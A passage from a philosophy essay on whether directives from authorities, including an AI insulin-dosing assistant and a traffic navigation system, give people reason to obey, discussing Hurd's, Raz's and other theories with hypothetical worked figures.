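Other people's compliance can give a user a further reason to comply. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a stadium over an hour. The trip home takes 20 minutes by the bridge and 25 by the tunnel. The bridge can carry ten cars a minute, or 600 in the hour, before a queue forms. A navigation system therefore sends 600 drivers to the bridge, evenly spaced, and 400 to the tunnel, which has plenty of room. Halfway through the hour, it directs one driver to the tunnel.

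If everyone else complies, she can save five minutes by taking the bridge. But the bridge is already full, so her car would delay each of the 300 cars behind it by six seconds, for a total of 30 minutes. This gives her a moral reason to take the tunnel, though not a very weighty one. Now suppose 100 of the drivers the system directed to the bridge have taken the tunnel instead, leaving regular gaps in the bridge traffic. Her car would then delay hardly anyone, so her reason to take the tunnel has almost disappeared, although the message on her screen is the same.

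The driver's reason to take the tunnel comes from the traffic, much as it comes from the crowd on Wolff's sinking ship. She would have the same reason if she had learned about the traffic from the radio. The directive can still look like a content-independent reason, because nothing about this driver made her the right person for the tunnel. If the system had sent her to the bridge and someone else to the tunnel, she could have taken the bridge without imposing on anyone.

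If she takes the bridge just to get home sooner, the 300 drivers behind her have a small complaint, but the system has none. If she is taking someone to hospital, the other drivers probably have no complaint either, and Quigley would want her to break her habit in a case like this.

Disagreement is again the harder case. Suppose the drivers learn that the system reserves the bridge for paying subscribers. Some of those it sends to the tunnel think this is unfair and take the bridge, while others think it is a reasonable way to fund the service. Nobody has a duty to accept the system's division, so each driver has to weigh the unfairness against a few seconds' delay for each of the people behind her. If enough of them switch, a queue will build up on the bridge until it adds about five minutes and the tunnel is just as quick. Everyone on the bridge, including those who switched to save time,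 will then take 25 minutes instead of 20.

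## Hurd's argument that obeying commands is irrational

In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd argues that an order alone cannot make it rational for someone to act against her own view of the merits. The stadium driver's reason to take the tunnel, for example, is the traffic, not the message on her screen.

In its short form, the argument is that a directive either requires what a person already has most reason to do, or it doesn't. If it does, it adds nothing, because she should do that anyway. If it doesn't, she shouldn't follow it. At a busy crossing at noon, a driver should wait at a red light because the cross traffic has a green one and is moving. On the empty boulevard at two in the morning, she should go because nothing is coming. The command to stop makes no difference to what she should do in either case.

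The short form proves less than it seems, because people often can't tell a correct directive from a mistaken one. The woman with diabetes would follow her assistant on the 95 evenings when it is right and ignore it on the other 5 if she knew which were which. Hurd's longer argument is about the reasoning of a person who obeys, so it doesn't assume that the person knows whether the command is correct.

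### The nine steps

The longer argument is a reply to Raz, who thinks the paradox comes from too simple a picture of practical reasoning. He distinguishes first-order reasons, which count for or against an act, from second-order reasons, which are reasons to act or not to act on some of the first-order ones. Exclusionary reasons are second-order. A person who obeys may therefore go against the balance of first-order reasons and still do what she ought to do, all things considered. Raz accepts that if these two standards were the same, the demands of authority would violate reason. Hurd tries to show that they are the same, in nine steps:

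1. If a command bars someone from acting on the reasons against what it directs, then for practical purposes it bars her from considering them.
2. If she can't consider the reasons against, she has no use for the other reasons in favour either, because the command is enough by itself.
3. So the only reason she should consider is that somebody gave the command.
4. If a command alone could make an act rational, then any act would be rational once somebody commanded it.
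5. If an act is rational only when it meets some other standard, then the command alone can't justify it.
6. Some commanded acts are not rational, so a command alone can't make an act rational.
7. So an act is rational only when it meets some other standard.
8. So a rational person must act for reasons other than the command.
9. So it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason.

Hurd's examples for the fourth step are orders to stand on one's head, quit one's job or fly a kamikaze mission. She compares the problem to the old theological puzzle of whether God's commands are right because he gives them, or he gives them because they are right. On the first view, an atrocity would become right if God commanded it. On the second, the standard of right and wrong is independent of God, and his commands only conform to it. Hurd thinks that commands relate to rationality in the same way, and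 that only the second answer is believable.

The first step is open to doubt, since Raz lets people think about the merits of a command as long as they don't act on their conclusions. Hurd answers that such thinking would be pointless, since it couldn't change what they do. She also thinks it would be risky, because people can't choose which of their reasons will move them, so someone who dwells on the case against a command may end up acting on it. But this doesn't show that the command forbids thinking about its merits, and in the insulin case such thinking needn't be pointless. The woman could inject the dose the assistant named, write down the one she would have chosen, and check her blood sugar later to see which dose was right.

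The eighth step is also doubtful, because it moves from what makes an act rational to what a person must have in mind when she does it. A patient may sensibly take a tablet on her doctor's word without knowing what the tablet does. She needs grounds for thinking there is a good reason to take it, but she doesn't need to know what that reason is. A defender of authority can say that a command from the right sort of commander provides such grounds.

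### The tired businesswoman and the reluctant son

Raz needs at least one clear case of a sensible person who declines to act on the balance of first-order reasons, and he offers the woman who turns down a business deal because she is too tired to judge it. Hurd replies that her tiredness is a reason for belief, since it gives her grounds to suspect that the deal has a flaw she would notice if rested. When she turns it down, she is still acting on the balance of first-order reasons, after allowing for her own unreliability. Leslie Green uses the same example in support of Raz and raises this objection, but according to Hurd he never explains how to overcome it.

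Hurd's account of the example should add that tiredness makes the woman's judgment less reliable in both directions, so the deal might be even better than it looks. Presumably she turns it down because she can live without a good deal, while a bad one could ruin her. That is an ordinary first-order reason, which supports Hurd's argument. The insulin case is different because the woman with diabetes can't safely do nothing, and doubting her own arithmetic isn't enough to determine which dose to take. She needs a second source of evidence, such as the assistant.

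Promises look like better examples of exclusionary reasons. Hurd describes a man who promises his sister that he will look after their mother while the sister is on vacation. After a few days he gets tired of it and hires a companion to take over. Many people would say that he hasn't taken his promise seriously, even if the arrangement does more good than harm. On Raz's view, the promise gave him a reason to help and also excluded his own inconvenience as a reason not to. Hurd replies that this shows only that people treat promises this way, not that it is rational to do so. If exclusionary reasons make no sense, philosophers will need a new theory of promising. Hurd accepts this consequence, which is milder than the one Wolff's critics pressed on him, that his view would forbid promises.

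### Why the fault is in reason and not in morals

Wolff objects to obedience on moral grounds, so an emergency might outweigh his objection. Hurd argues that obedience is irrational, and if the idea of a reason to obey is incoherent, even an emergency can't give us one.

Hurd's argument is also more permissive than Wolff's about relying on other people's opinions. Wolff's stricter standard requires a person to see for herself why an action is right. Hurd requires only that she act on the reasons as best she can judge them, and another person's opinion can improve that judgment. Hurd's 1991 article also does not treat deciding for oneself as valuable in its own right. Wolff values political participation because it lets citizens make their own laws, even when the laws turn out worse. Hurd answers that a rational person would want to take part only if this led to better results. By that standard,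 the woman has no reason to insist on choosing her own dose if the assistant chooses better.

Hurd's view is closer to Wolff's in a later essay, *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn’t)* (Hurd, 2005). She writes that her children may make more mistakes by choosing freely than she would make for them, but that the mistakes will at least be theirs. She calls owning one's mistakes a minimum condition of a well-lived life. Hurd concedes here that obedience might lead to fewer mistakes, so this point can't be part of the argument that obedience is irrational. It is also more convincing for decisions about jobs and marriages than for medical decisions such as how much insulin to take.

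Hurd (1999) had already given the paradox a moral form in her book *Moral Combat*, moving from her 1991 question of how a command could make an irrational act rational to how it could make a wrong act right. The book is about cases in which a citizen may have a duty to break an unjust law while a judge has a duty to punish her for it. The conflict would disappear if the law always gave citizens an overriding reason to obey. In the chapter *The Indefensibility of Practical Authority*, Hurd argues that the law doesn't, because it cannot give people reasons to do what morality would otherwise prohibit.

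The 2005 essay combines both versions by arguing that someone who wants people to follow rules against their better judgment must show either that blind obedience is reasonable or that it can be right to do wrong knowingly. The usual argument for the second option is that people who always follow a good rule will do right more often in the long run. Hurd calls this "just silly". She thinks that if all the reasons behind a rule favour breaking it today, it is irrelevant that the same person might break it by mistake another day.

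The moral version is easier to accept than the rational one, but it covers fewer cases. It applies only when the act would otherwise be wrong, whereas Wolff objects to obeying even good commands. A nurse can't excuse withholding insulin that her patient plainly needs by saying that she followed her software's instruction. The woman choosing her own dose is in a different position, because she doesn't know that the smaller dose is wrong and has good evidence that it is right.

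### Legitimate commanders and the unreliable calculator

Raz's followers can answer the kamikaze example by saying that a command makes an act rational only if it comes from a legitimate authority acting within its limits. The assistant seems to pass Raz's test of legitimacy easily, since the woman does better by following it than by relying on her own judgment.

Hurd argues that to know whether an authority passes this test, a person would have to work out for herself what to do in each case and compare her answers with the authority's. But the authority's commands bar her from doing that. A trial period doesn't solve the problem, because an authority that was reliable last year may not be reliable now, so the comparisons must go on for as long as it claims to be legitimate. Hurd argues that the same problem arises if an authority acts within its limits only when its directives reflect the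 reasons people already have, because people can't check whether it has done so without weighing those reasons.

Raz partly answers this by arguing that authorities lose their legitimacy through clear mistakes, not great ones. In his example of adding up thirty numbers, if exactly one number has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by several thousand may look fine until somebody does the sum again. People can notice clear mistakes without going through the authority's reasoning, so they can supervise it without doing its work.

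Hurd replies with the example of a calculator that goes wrong only on hard sums. None of its mistakes are clear, so someone who looked only for clear mistakes would trust it completely. The only way to find the fault is to check the hard sums. She thinks a government could be like this, with laws that are systematically mistaken in ways that are hard to see.

An AI with a good average record could have the same fault. Suppose 90 of the 100 questions in the assistant's record were about ordinary evenings and 10 were about evenings when the woman was ill. The assistant got all 90 ordinary questions right but only 5 of the other 10, while she got 63 of the ordinary questions and 7 of the others right. The totals are still 95 for the assistant and 70 for her. If she is ill tonight, the assistant is no more reliable than a coin toss between the two doses, and she should trust her own calculation.

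But finding this fault doesn't require her to weigh the reasons each time the assistant gives her a dose. Other people can test the assistant on difficult cases, as engineers test calculators. She can also check her old blood sugar readings, since a wrong dose of insulin usually affects them within hours. If an update changes the software, somebody should test it again. Hurd's objection is much stronger against governments, because a bad law may never produce a result that shows everyone it was bad.

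In a footnote, Hurd also argues that a person who obeys a mistaken law acts rationally one fewer time over the long run. This counts only the losses from obedience, but obeying the assistant also gives the woman the correct dose on evenings when she would have chosen the wrong one. Over 100 evenings, she gets 25 more correct doses by obeying than by choosing for herself.

In the footnote, Hurd also counts acts by whether they fit the actual balance of reasons, whereas her original paradox was about acting against the balance as one sees it. By the footnote's measure, the woman would act irrationally on 30 evenings in 100 if she always trusted her own judgment.

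### Exceptions, exclusions and lighter reasons

Other defences try to make commands less demanding, for example by saying that they have unstated exceptions. John Rawls argued that promises have such exceptions, because a person who makes a promise doesn't mean to keep it whatever happens. Hurd replies that if there were an exception every time a command conflicted with the merits, commands would never require anything new. If only some conflicts are exceptions, a person has to weigh the reasons to find out whether her case is an exception.

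A second defence is that commands exclude only some reasons. When the mother orders her son to take his umbrella, he may have to ignore that he feels silly carrying it, but he can still consider that it is broken or belongs to someone else. His mother didn't tell him which reasons to ignore. On Raz's view, he should ignore those that would make him act worse if he counted them. To find out whether embarrassment is one of these, he would have to compare all the times when counting it led him to the right answer with all the times when it didn't. Hurd points out that this is more work than deciding whether to take the umbrella.

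The legal philosopher Stephen Perry suggests instead that a command reduces the weight of the reasons against obeying it. The son could then consider every reason, but his embarrassment would count for less. Hurd asks why his embarrassment should matter less just because his mother gave a command. If the answer is that he will do better in the long run this way, he must again compare the results with and without the adjustment.

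Hurd gives essentially the same reply each time. Somebody has to apply the limit in a limited command, and she argues that the person who receives the command can do this only by weighing the reasons they were told not to weigh. This is convincing when nothing marks the limit in advance, as with the travel ban in Quigley's example.

Hurd's argument is less convincing when the limit is easy to see. If the assistant's instructions tell users not to rely on it when they have a fever, the woman can take her temperature. Whoever wrote that instruction had to weigh the reasons for it, but she doesn't have to weigh them again tonight. Hurd is right that a command can't exclude all deliberation and still have sensible limits, but she doesn't show that applying the limits always takes as much deliberation as deciding without the command.

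### Law as evidence

Hurd considers whether the law might work like a weighty request. The mother could admit that she can't command her son, but add that he owes her a great deal and that doing as she asks is a good way to repay her. Her request would then usually decide the matter without excluding his other reasons. Hurd finds this coherent, but after looking at reciprocity, gratitude, consent and a duty to support just institutions, she can't find anything that would give even a democratic government's wishes this kind of weight.

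Hurd concludes that the law can be at most a theoretical authority. If a legislature decrees that all contracts must be in writing, it gives people evidence that written contracts are a good idea, perhaps because they prevent fraud and make clear what the parties agreed. A majority vote is evidence too if majorities are more likely than individuals to be right about such things, though Hurd doesn't argue that they are. She also considers whether advice might lead to a parallel paradox about belief, and concludes that it doesn't.

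This leaves the problem of how to recognise a theoretical authority without already being one. Hurd argues that we can judge the source without judging its conclusions. The source must be properly motivated to find the right answer, and it must have better resources for finding it than we do, such as more facts and more time to deliberate. For example, somebody who couldn't run a medical trial may still know what a well-run one requires.

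Hurd's earlier article *Sovereignty in Silence* (1990) applies both conditions to legislatures, and asks why anyone should listen to them rather than to the Mormon Church or IBM. Some economists think that legislators mostly pursue their own interests. Hurd replies that institutions can make up for bad motives, as courts do when they find the truth through lawyers who are only trying to win. Legislators have to defend their bills as serving the public interest, and judges interpret statutes as if they had a public purpose. As for resources, legislatures can gather a lot of information, and their members bring many points of view.

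The motivation condition is hard to apply to software, but people can apply it to the company that makes the software. If the assistant's maker earned a commission on every unit of insulin, the woman would have a reason to distrust recommendations of larger doses, however good the assistant's data was. *Moral Combat* also makes the condition less important. In the chapter *The Limits of Advisory Authority*, Hurd separates advisory authority, which comes from the expertise of the lawmakers, from theoretical authority, which belongs to the law itself. A law has theoretical authority if it enables people to act morally more often than they otherwise could, whatever the lawmakers believed or intended. By the same test, the assistant has theoretical authority if the woman chooses the right dose more often with it than without it, whether or not software can have beliefs or motives.

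This is in tension with Hurd's reply to Raz. If people can recognise a reliable adviser from its motives and resources, without checking its answers, they should be able to recognise a reliable commander in the same way. Her claim that they would have to weigh the reasons in every case then looks too strong. She can still rely on the short form of the argument. Once the woman knows the assistant is reliable, she already has good grounds to think the smaller dose is right, and it is unclear what a command to take it would add.

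### Strong evidence about tonight's dose

On Hurd's view, then, "take the smaller dose" is strong evidence that the smaller dose is right, since the assistant is right in at least six out of seven disagreements. Before the woman saw the message, the reasons as she saw them favoured the larger dose. Now they favour the smaller one, and she would be foolish to ignore this. If she injects the smaller dose, she acts on her own judgment of the reasons, although she still can't find the mistake in her calculation.

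Hurd's argument doesn't limit how strong this evidence can be. An assistant that was right 999 times in 1,000 would still only be giving evidence, but the woman would hardly ever have good grounds to go against it. She should still be open to other evidence, and if she notices that the assistant has calculated the dose from her husband's profile, she should put the syringe down. Raz could agree because this is a clear mistake, so he and Hurd would often give her the same instructions.

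They would also disagree less than one might expect about how the woman should prepare for her weaknesses. Another legal philosopher, Scott Shapiro, suggests that people who accept an authority might bind themselves mentally to obey it, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. Hurd doubts that anyone can do this by willpower, and points out that Ulysses needed real ropes. But she thinks it is sensible to change one's circumstances to avoid temptation, and says she lets other people drive when she can so that she won't second-guess red lights and speed limits. The woman could likewise get a pump that automatically gives the assistant's dose, which might be a reasonable choice and would leave no directive for her to obey.

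### Alexander's gap

Even if users should treat an AI's directives as advice, its providers may have good reasons to want users to obey them. In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) argues that what people have reason to do can always differ from what they have reason to want their rules and officials to require of them. In a version of this argument that Hurd discusses, citizens who know that an institution is fallible will sometimes disagree with its decisions and act on their own. If their mistakes are worse than the institution's, everyone has a reason to want the institution to demand compliance, and even to claim authority it doesn't have.

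Suppose a clinic gives the assistant to its patients and finds that they override it on 10 evenings in 100. The patient is right on 2 of those evenings, and the assistant is right on the other 8. If nobody overrode it, there would be 6 fewer wrong doses. The clinic therefore has a good reason to phrase the assistant's messages as orders and tell patients they must follow them. But a patient who finds that the assistant has used the wrong profile still has an excellent reason to override it. The clinic can't write a simple rule that stops the 8 mistakes and allows the 2 corrections, because the patients who are wrong also think they are right.

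Hurd calls Alexander's argument the most sophisticated defence of punishing civil disobedience she has met. She replies that it concerns how the law should guide people, not what authority the law has. Likewise, the clinic's reason for demanding obedience does not prove that its patients owe it obedience. In *Exclusionary Rules* (2018), Hurd returns to the gap and treats it as a reason to doubt that exclusionary reasons exist. If the clinic's patients shared that doubt, they would read its orders as advice, and the stricter wording might stop working.

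The clinic would also have to decide what to do about patients who disobey. Hurd wants people who wrongly break a rule to be penalised, but for misjudging the reasons, not for breaking the rule. In *Legal Practices Without Moral Combat*, a later chapter of her 1999 book, she concludes that nobody can justifiably punish an offender whose act was justified. If the clinic took the assistant away from every patient who overrode it, it would penalise those who were right as well as those who were wrong.

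## Raz's defence of authority and the other replies to Hurd

Raz thinks that obeying someone else can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. He set out this view most fully in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* and called it the service conception, because authorities earn their position by serving the people they direct. As Gur points out, Raz argues that people can obey and still keep their autonomy, without denying that autonomy has the moral importance Wolff gives it.

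Raz revisits the theory in his 2006 article *The Problem of Authority*, where he asks what could justify anyone in demanding that other people subject their wills to hers. He also asks the theoretical question of how she could give them new duties just by expressing an intention to do so. His answer to both questions relies on three theses.

### The three theses

According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Raz models authority on an arbitrator. If two people ask her to settle a dispute about a debt, she ought to consider what they agreed and what each has paid, not which of them she would like to win. Likewise, a law that requires parents to care for their children reflects a duty parents already have. The insulin assistant meets this standard if it bases its directives on the woman's meal, her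 blood sugar and the way her body usually responds.

The normal justification thesis is about who has authority. In an early version, quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. In the 2006 article, Raz adds that the question must be one on which acting well matters more than deciding for oneself.

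Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, a directive "should exclude and take the place of some of" the hearer's other reasons. Once the arbitrator has ruled, the debtor can still think that she misread the contract, but he ought to pay what she says he owes. Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, which is critical of Raz, explains why Raz wants the directive to replace these reasons instead of joining them. The arbitrator has already weighed the contract, so if the debtor weighs it again alongside her ruling, he either ends up defying her or counts the contract twice.

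### One thousand doses

Raz's main argument for pre-emption is about track records, and the insulin case can illustrate it with simple numbers. In a hypothetical series of 1,000 choices like tonight's, the assistant is right 95% of the time and the woman 70%. Their mistakes are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on evenings when the assistant is wrong.

| | She is right | She is wrong | Total |
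|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| Assistant is wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If she always follows the assistant, she takes the right dose 950 times. If she always follows her own calculation, she takes it 700 times. They disagree on 320 evenings, and the assistant is right on 285 of these, or 89%, while she is right on 35. (Without the assumption of independence, the assistant would still be right in at least six disagreements out of seven.)

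Raz thinks it is a mistake to compromise by mostly following the assistant and overruling it now and then. In a passage that Hurd quotes, he writes that he can match an authority's performance only by allowing its judgment "to pre-empt mine altogether". The figures support him. If the woman overrules the assistant in one disagreement in five, on only a hunch, she will overrule it 64 times. She can expect to gain 7 correct doses and lose 57, which leaves her with 900.

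Even a fairly good hunch may not help. Suppose she feels certain in 21 of the 35 disagreements in which she is right, and in 57 of the 285 in which she is wrong. Her certainty is then a sign that she is right, since it is three times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. But if she overrules the assistant whenever she feels certain, she gains 21 correct doses and loses 57, and finishes with 914. The feeling would have to be more than eight times as common when she is right to be worth acting on, because when they disagree she is wrong about eight times as often as she is right.

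None of this yet shows that she should treat the directive as more than evidence. If she gave the assistant's record its full weight every time, she would conclude on each of the 320 evenings that the assistant was probably right, and she would also finish with 950. Pre-emption does better only for people who weigh evidence badly, for instance by trusting their own certainty too much. The South Korean pension savers who moved about halfway towards an AI's recommendation may have made a similar mistake, though nobody can say which of their portfolios was right.

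### The thirty-five evenings

Raz accepts that a legitimate authority will sometimes be wrong. He even allows that a person may do better by always obeying a just government, including its morally reprehensible directives, than by relying on himself. But he argues that a policy can be rational even if some of the acts it requires are mistaken. Hurd doesn't think long-run success can make a mistaken act rational. In the insulin case, she could point to the 35 evenings on which the woman worked out the right dose but injected a wrong one.

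But the woman can't tell which evenings those are. On all 320 she has the same evidence: the assistant's record, its answer, and her own calculation, in which she can find no mistake. On that evidence, the assistant's dose has an 89% chance of being right, so taking it is rational every time, including the 35 times when it turns out badly. Likewise, taking an umbrella because the forecast gives an 89% chance of rain is rational even on days when it stays dry.

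This answers Hurd, but it defends each injection on the evidence available that evening, so the policy adds nothing to the justification. Hurd agrees that a reliable source provides evidence. The policy matters only if the woman sees some sign that tonight is one of the 35, short of the kind of clear mistake that Raz would let her act on. If the sign makes it likely that the assistant is wrong, a policy with an exception for such signs would get more doses right than one without, and if it doesn't, she should follow the assistant.

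Raz's idea seems most useful when people can't tell a good sign from a bad one, which is often the case. A man who has had three drinks may feel perfectly able to drive, because alcohol affects that feeling as much as it affects his driving. If he asks himself each time whether he is fit to drive, he will sometimes get the wrong answer, so he does better to treat the question as closed. Low blood sugar can cloud judgment in much the same way. Hurd would presumably say, as she does about Raz's tired businesswoman, that the drinker simply has reason to doubt his own opinion. That is true, but he would have to keep that doubt in mind after three drinks, and he may find it easier to stick to a rule he never reconsiders.

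### Testing the assistant without doing its work

Hurd is right that a single trial period can't establish an authority's reliability for good. But the testing can continue without covering every case.

A clinic could pick 100 of the 1,000 evenings at random and have a specialist work out from the later blood sugar readings which dose was right. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, only about one such sample in a hundred will have fewer than 90 correct doses. An assistant no better than the woman would average 70. The clinic can therefore tell the two apart without anyone reconsidering the other 900 doses, and it can draw a new sample every month. The woman has no part in the testing when she picks up the syringe, so she can still treat the directive as settled.

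Random sampling works less well against a fault that appears only in rare cases, like the one in Hurd's calculator. If the woman has a stomach bug one evening in fifty, a sample of 100 evenings will include about two when she is ill. The clinic would have to guess which conditions might cause trouble and test many more cases where they occur. Raz's theory requires that people be able to know who has authority over them, and publishing the test results would help meet this requirement.

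Some of Raz's critics have the opposite worry. They argue that if each person judges for herself where an authority's competence ends, she isn't deferring to it, only agreeing with it case by case. This would follow if the limits were always as hard to find as the answers, but some limits, like a warning about fever, are easy to see.

### When nothing was settled before

In its short form, Hurd's dilemma assumes that the hearer already has most reason to do something before anyone issues a directive, but sometimes there is no such thing. Suppose two parents care for a son with diabetes who needs one injection at bedtime, and it doesn't matter which of them gives it. If both inject him, he gets a dangerous double dose, and if neither does, he gets nothing. Their app displays "father tonight". The father now has an excellent reason to give the injection and the mother has an excellent reason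 not to, and neither had such a reason before. The directive neither repeated nor went against what they already had most reason to do.

The app needed no expertise for this and could have picked a parent at random. If it had named the mother, the parents' reasons would have been reversed. Rosen thinks Raz is wrong to explain all authority in the same way. He distinguishes epistemic authority, which people accept because the source is more likely to be right, from decisionist authority, which they accept for reasons such as coordination, consent or fair procedure.

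The two kinds of authority differ when the hearer spots a mistake. If the mother sees that the app has miscalculated the dose, she has no reason to want anyone to inject it. If she merely thinks it chose the wrong parent, because she is gentler with the needle, she should still leave the injection to her husband, who is already washing his hands. A message such as "father, four units" combines both kinds of authority, and Rosen thinks that few real authorities are purely of one kind. Raz includes coordination among the services that authorities provide, but his argument for pre-emption is about superior judgment. The parents would have reason to go along with the app's choice of parent even if its judgment were no better than theirs.

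Coordination shows that the short form of the dilemma leaves something out, but it gives neither the app nor the navigation system at the stadium a right to obedience. If the mother finds her husband's phone switched off, she should ask him in person, whatever her own phone displays. Hurd can accept all of this, because the mother acts on ordinary first-order reasons throughout.

### Reasons waiting for a trigger

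The moral and legal philosopher David Enoch has a more general account of how one person can give another a reason. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), he distinguishes epistemic reason-giving, which is pointing out a reason someone already had, from triggering, which is changing the facts so that a conditional reason now applies. For example, a pharmacy's customers always had reason to arrive before it closed, so if it starts closing at six instead of eight, they gain a reason to come before six. Requests are more puzzling, because someone who asks a friend to read a draft seems to create a reason from nothing. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and explains it by the speaker's complex intentions and the normative background to the request.

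In a related paper, Enoch applies these ideas to law. According to Bix's *On (Not) Explaining Law's Reason-Giving Power* (2012), Enoch concludes that laws don't give reasons in any special way. A new law changes the facts, and the changed facts trigger reasons that people already had.

An AI's directive can also add a reason to act, even when it isn't evidence of anything. Suppose the woman joined a trial of the assistant and promised to take the doses it named, unless she saw some danger, so that the researchers could use her results. If the assistant tells her to take the smaller dose, she has a reason to take it that she would not otherwise have, and she would have had a reason to take the larger dose if it had named that one instead. But the reason gets its force from the promise, and the directive only determines what the promise requires. Without a promise, a defender of authority would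 have to find some other conditional reason, and can't just assume that the woman has a reason to do whatever a reliable assistant tells her, because that is what Hurd denies.

Triggering also covers cases without authority. Wolff's thief, for example, triggers a reason to hand over a wallet when he draws his gun. Enoch appeals to intentions to separate threats from requests and commands, but critics doubt that this works. The appeal also makes it uncertain whether software could make a request, though software could still trigger reasons, as a thermometer does.

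### Committing oneself in advance

Scott Shapiro's comparison with Ulysses also supplies a reply to Hurd. Someone who has committed herself to obeying may no longer be able to disobey when the command arrives. Reason can't require her to do what she can't, so she isn't irrational if she obeys a mistaken command.

The insulin figures show why someone might want to make such a commitment. If the woman would otherwise overrule the assistant whenever she felt certain, committing herself would give her 36 more correct doses in every 1,000. She could commit in the morning, when she is rested and has eaten, for evenings when she may be tired and may not have eaten.

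Much depends on how firm the commitment is. If she can't break it at all, she may have been rational to make it, but in the evening she no longer has a choice, and she would be bound even if the assistant had used her husband's profile. If she can break it, she can ask whether to break it tonight, which raises Hurd's question again. Most real commitments can be broken, but with some difficulty. That difficulty is useful because it makes her less likely to act on a passing feeling while still letting her respond to new evidence. Shapiro therefore gives her a good reason to become less easily swayed, but not a reason to obey once she has good grounds for thinking that the directive is wrong.

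### Doing as directed

Hurd's longer argument concludes that it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason. Hershovitz (2011), in *The Authority of Law*, offers a way to avoid this conclusion. He thinks an authority claims only that people should do as it directs, whatever their reasons, and he rejects the definition of obedience as acting because of the law. That definition creates a puzzle about just laws. A decent person refrains from murder because it is wrong, which is a better reason than the statute, so even a just law against murder would seem to have no claim to her obedience.

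Raz takes a similar view of the law. In a passage Hurd quotes, he writes that he does all the law requires of him "if my actions comply with it". Craig (2009), whose thesis *Raz and His Critics* defends Raz, is less sure. He thinks compliance may be enough for traffic laws, but that authorities seem to demand more when they forbid people to harm their fellow citizens.

If Hershovitz is right, much of the difficulty disappears. A woman who injects the smaller dose because the assistant is probably right has done everything that even a commander could demand, while acting on her own judgment of the evidence. Wolff's argument also loses a premise, because it relies on the definition of obedience that Hershovitz rejects.

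But this doesn't help with a directive she knows is wrong. A commander who cares only about her conduct still wants her to inject the wrong dose, and she still needs a reason to do it. Hershovitz also proposes that an order can make the hearer accountable to the person who gave it, which might supply that reason. This accountability would depend on the commander's standing, a position that entitles him to make demands of her, not on how often he is right.

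### What the clinic may demand

None of these replies closes the gap Alexander identified between what it makes sense for an authority to demand and what it makes sense for each person to do. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls this gap the asymmetry of authority, and Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that it is a problem for any system of rules.

The clinic that provides the assistant has good reason to tell patients like the woman never to overrule it. If they always follow it, they get 950 of the 1,000 doses right. If they somehow overruled it only on the evenings when they were right and it was wrong, they would get 985 right. If they overruled it in every disagreement, they would get 700 right. Overruling the assistant could therefore gain them at most 35 correct doses, while doing so in every disagreement would lose them 250.

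Suppose the woman started taking steroid tablets this morning. Steroids raise blood sugar, and the assistant has no way to record them. She can explain why it is recommending too small a dose, so she has good reason to think the larger one is right, though it would be wiser still to ring the clinic if it is open. The clinic's demand and her refusal are both sensible. Raz can say that the assistant has no authority over her tonight, because she wouldn't do better by following it.

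The clinic can narrow the gap by adding a question about steroids, but it won't think of everything. It could also threaten to withdraw the assistant from patients who overrule it, but then their new reason to comply would be the threat. Or it could exaggerate and tell patients that the assistant is never wrong. Alexander and Sherwin take this kind of solution seriously, though they recognise that it relies on deception. A patient who discovered the truth might stop trusting the assistant on the 285 evenings when she needs it most.

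### Whether to regret a mistaken act of obedience

A person is sometimes right to follow a mistaken directive. Whether she should feel regret depends on whether the reasons that the directive excluded still bind her. On Raz's view, legitimate authority helps people do what they have most reason to do, so she seems to have nothing to regret. His critics reply that a reason can still bind a person after it has been defeated.

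One of Raz's own examples is Colin, who promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions that affect the boy's education. Colin would love to leave his job and write. Because of the promise, he may not count that wish as a reason to leave if leaving would affect the boy's education. But it was a good reason before he promised, and it would be strange if he felt nothing about giving up his writing.

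John Rawls gives a harsher example. A society is close to civil war, and the only way to stop the armed groups is to convict anyone who has guns hidden on their property, including people who didn't know the guns were there. Even if this law is justified, an official who convicts those unknowing people without regret seems to be missing something.

Sceptics about regret point out that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if the official ought to enforce the law and can't also spare the innocent, she has done nothing wrong and has nothing to regret. Philosophers such as Bernard Williams answer that she could have done either, though not both, and that she still had a reason to spare the innocent and failed to act on it.

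This argument is persuasive about Colin and the official, but it doesn't transfer easily to the insulin dose. The woman's calculation was evidence about which dose was right, not a separate obligation, and better evidence outweighed it. If she wakes up with high blood sugar after one of the 35 evenings, she can be sorry about the result and annoyed that she had the right answer. But she hasn't let anybody down, and she should defer to the assistant again the next time they disagree. A nurse who follows a sensible rule against overruling the assistant, and sees a patient suffer for it, has more to regret, because she also owed the patient her care.

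### Authority for one patient, advice for another

On Raz's theory, the assistant could have authority over the woman. She gets 950 doses right by following it and 700 by following her own calculations, and getting a dose of insulin right surely matters more than choosing it unaided. None of the three theses requires an authority to be a human being or to hold an office. Craig quotes the political philosopher R. B. Friedman's distinction between being "an authority" on a subject, as a scientist is, and being "in authority", as an official is. By Raz's test, a source that is a good enough authority on what someone should do can be in authority over her on that subject, so reliability could justify obedience as well as advice.

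However, the normal justification thesis compares accepting directives as binding with trying to follow one's reasons directly. It doesn't cover people who treat the directives as strong evidence, and for some of them reliability may not be enough to make the directives binding. If the woman acts on her feelings of certainty, she gets 914 doses right by taking the assistant's word as advice and 950 by taking it as binding, so Raz's reasoning gives her grounds to take it as binding. Her neighbour has the same illness, the same assistant and the same accuracy, but he always gives the assistant's record its full weight. He gets 950 right either way, so the assistant need only be his adviser. Raz already thinks authority varies with how much people know, and here it would also vary with how well they take advice.

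## Why being right more often may not give a right to command

On Raz's service conception, the insulin assistant may have authority over the woman because she gets more doses right by treating its instructions as binding. Many philosophers think this makes authority too easy to acquire. They accept that parents, judges and head chefs can give binding orders, but they think authority depends on the relationship between the two parties, which a record of correct answers can't establish by itself.

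### The alarm clock and the pension fund

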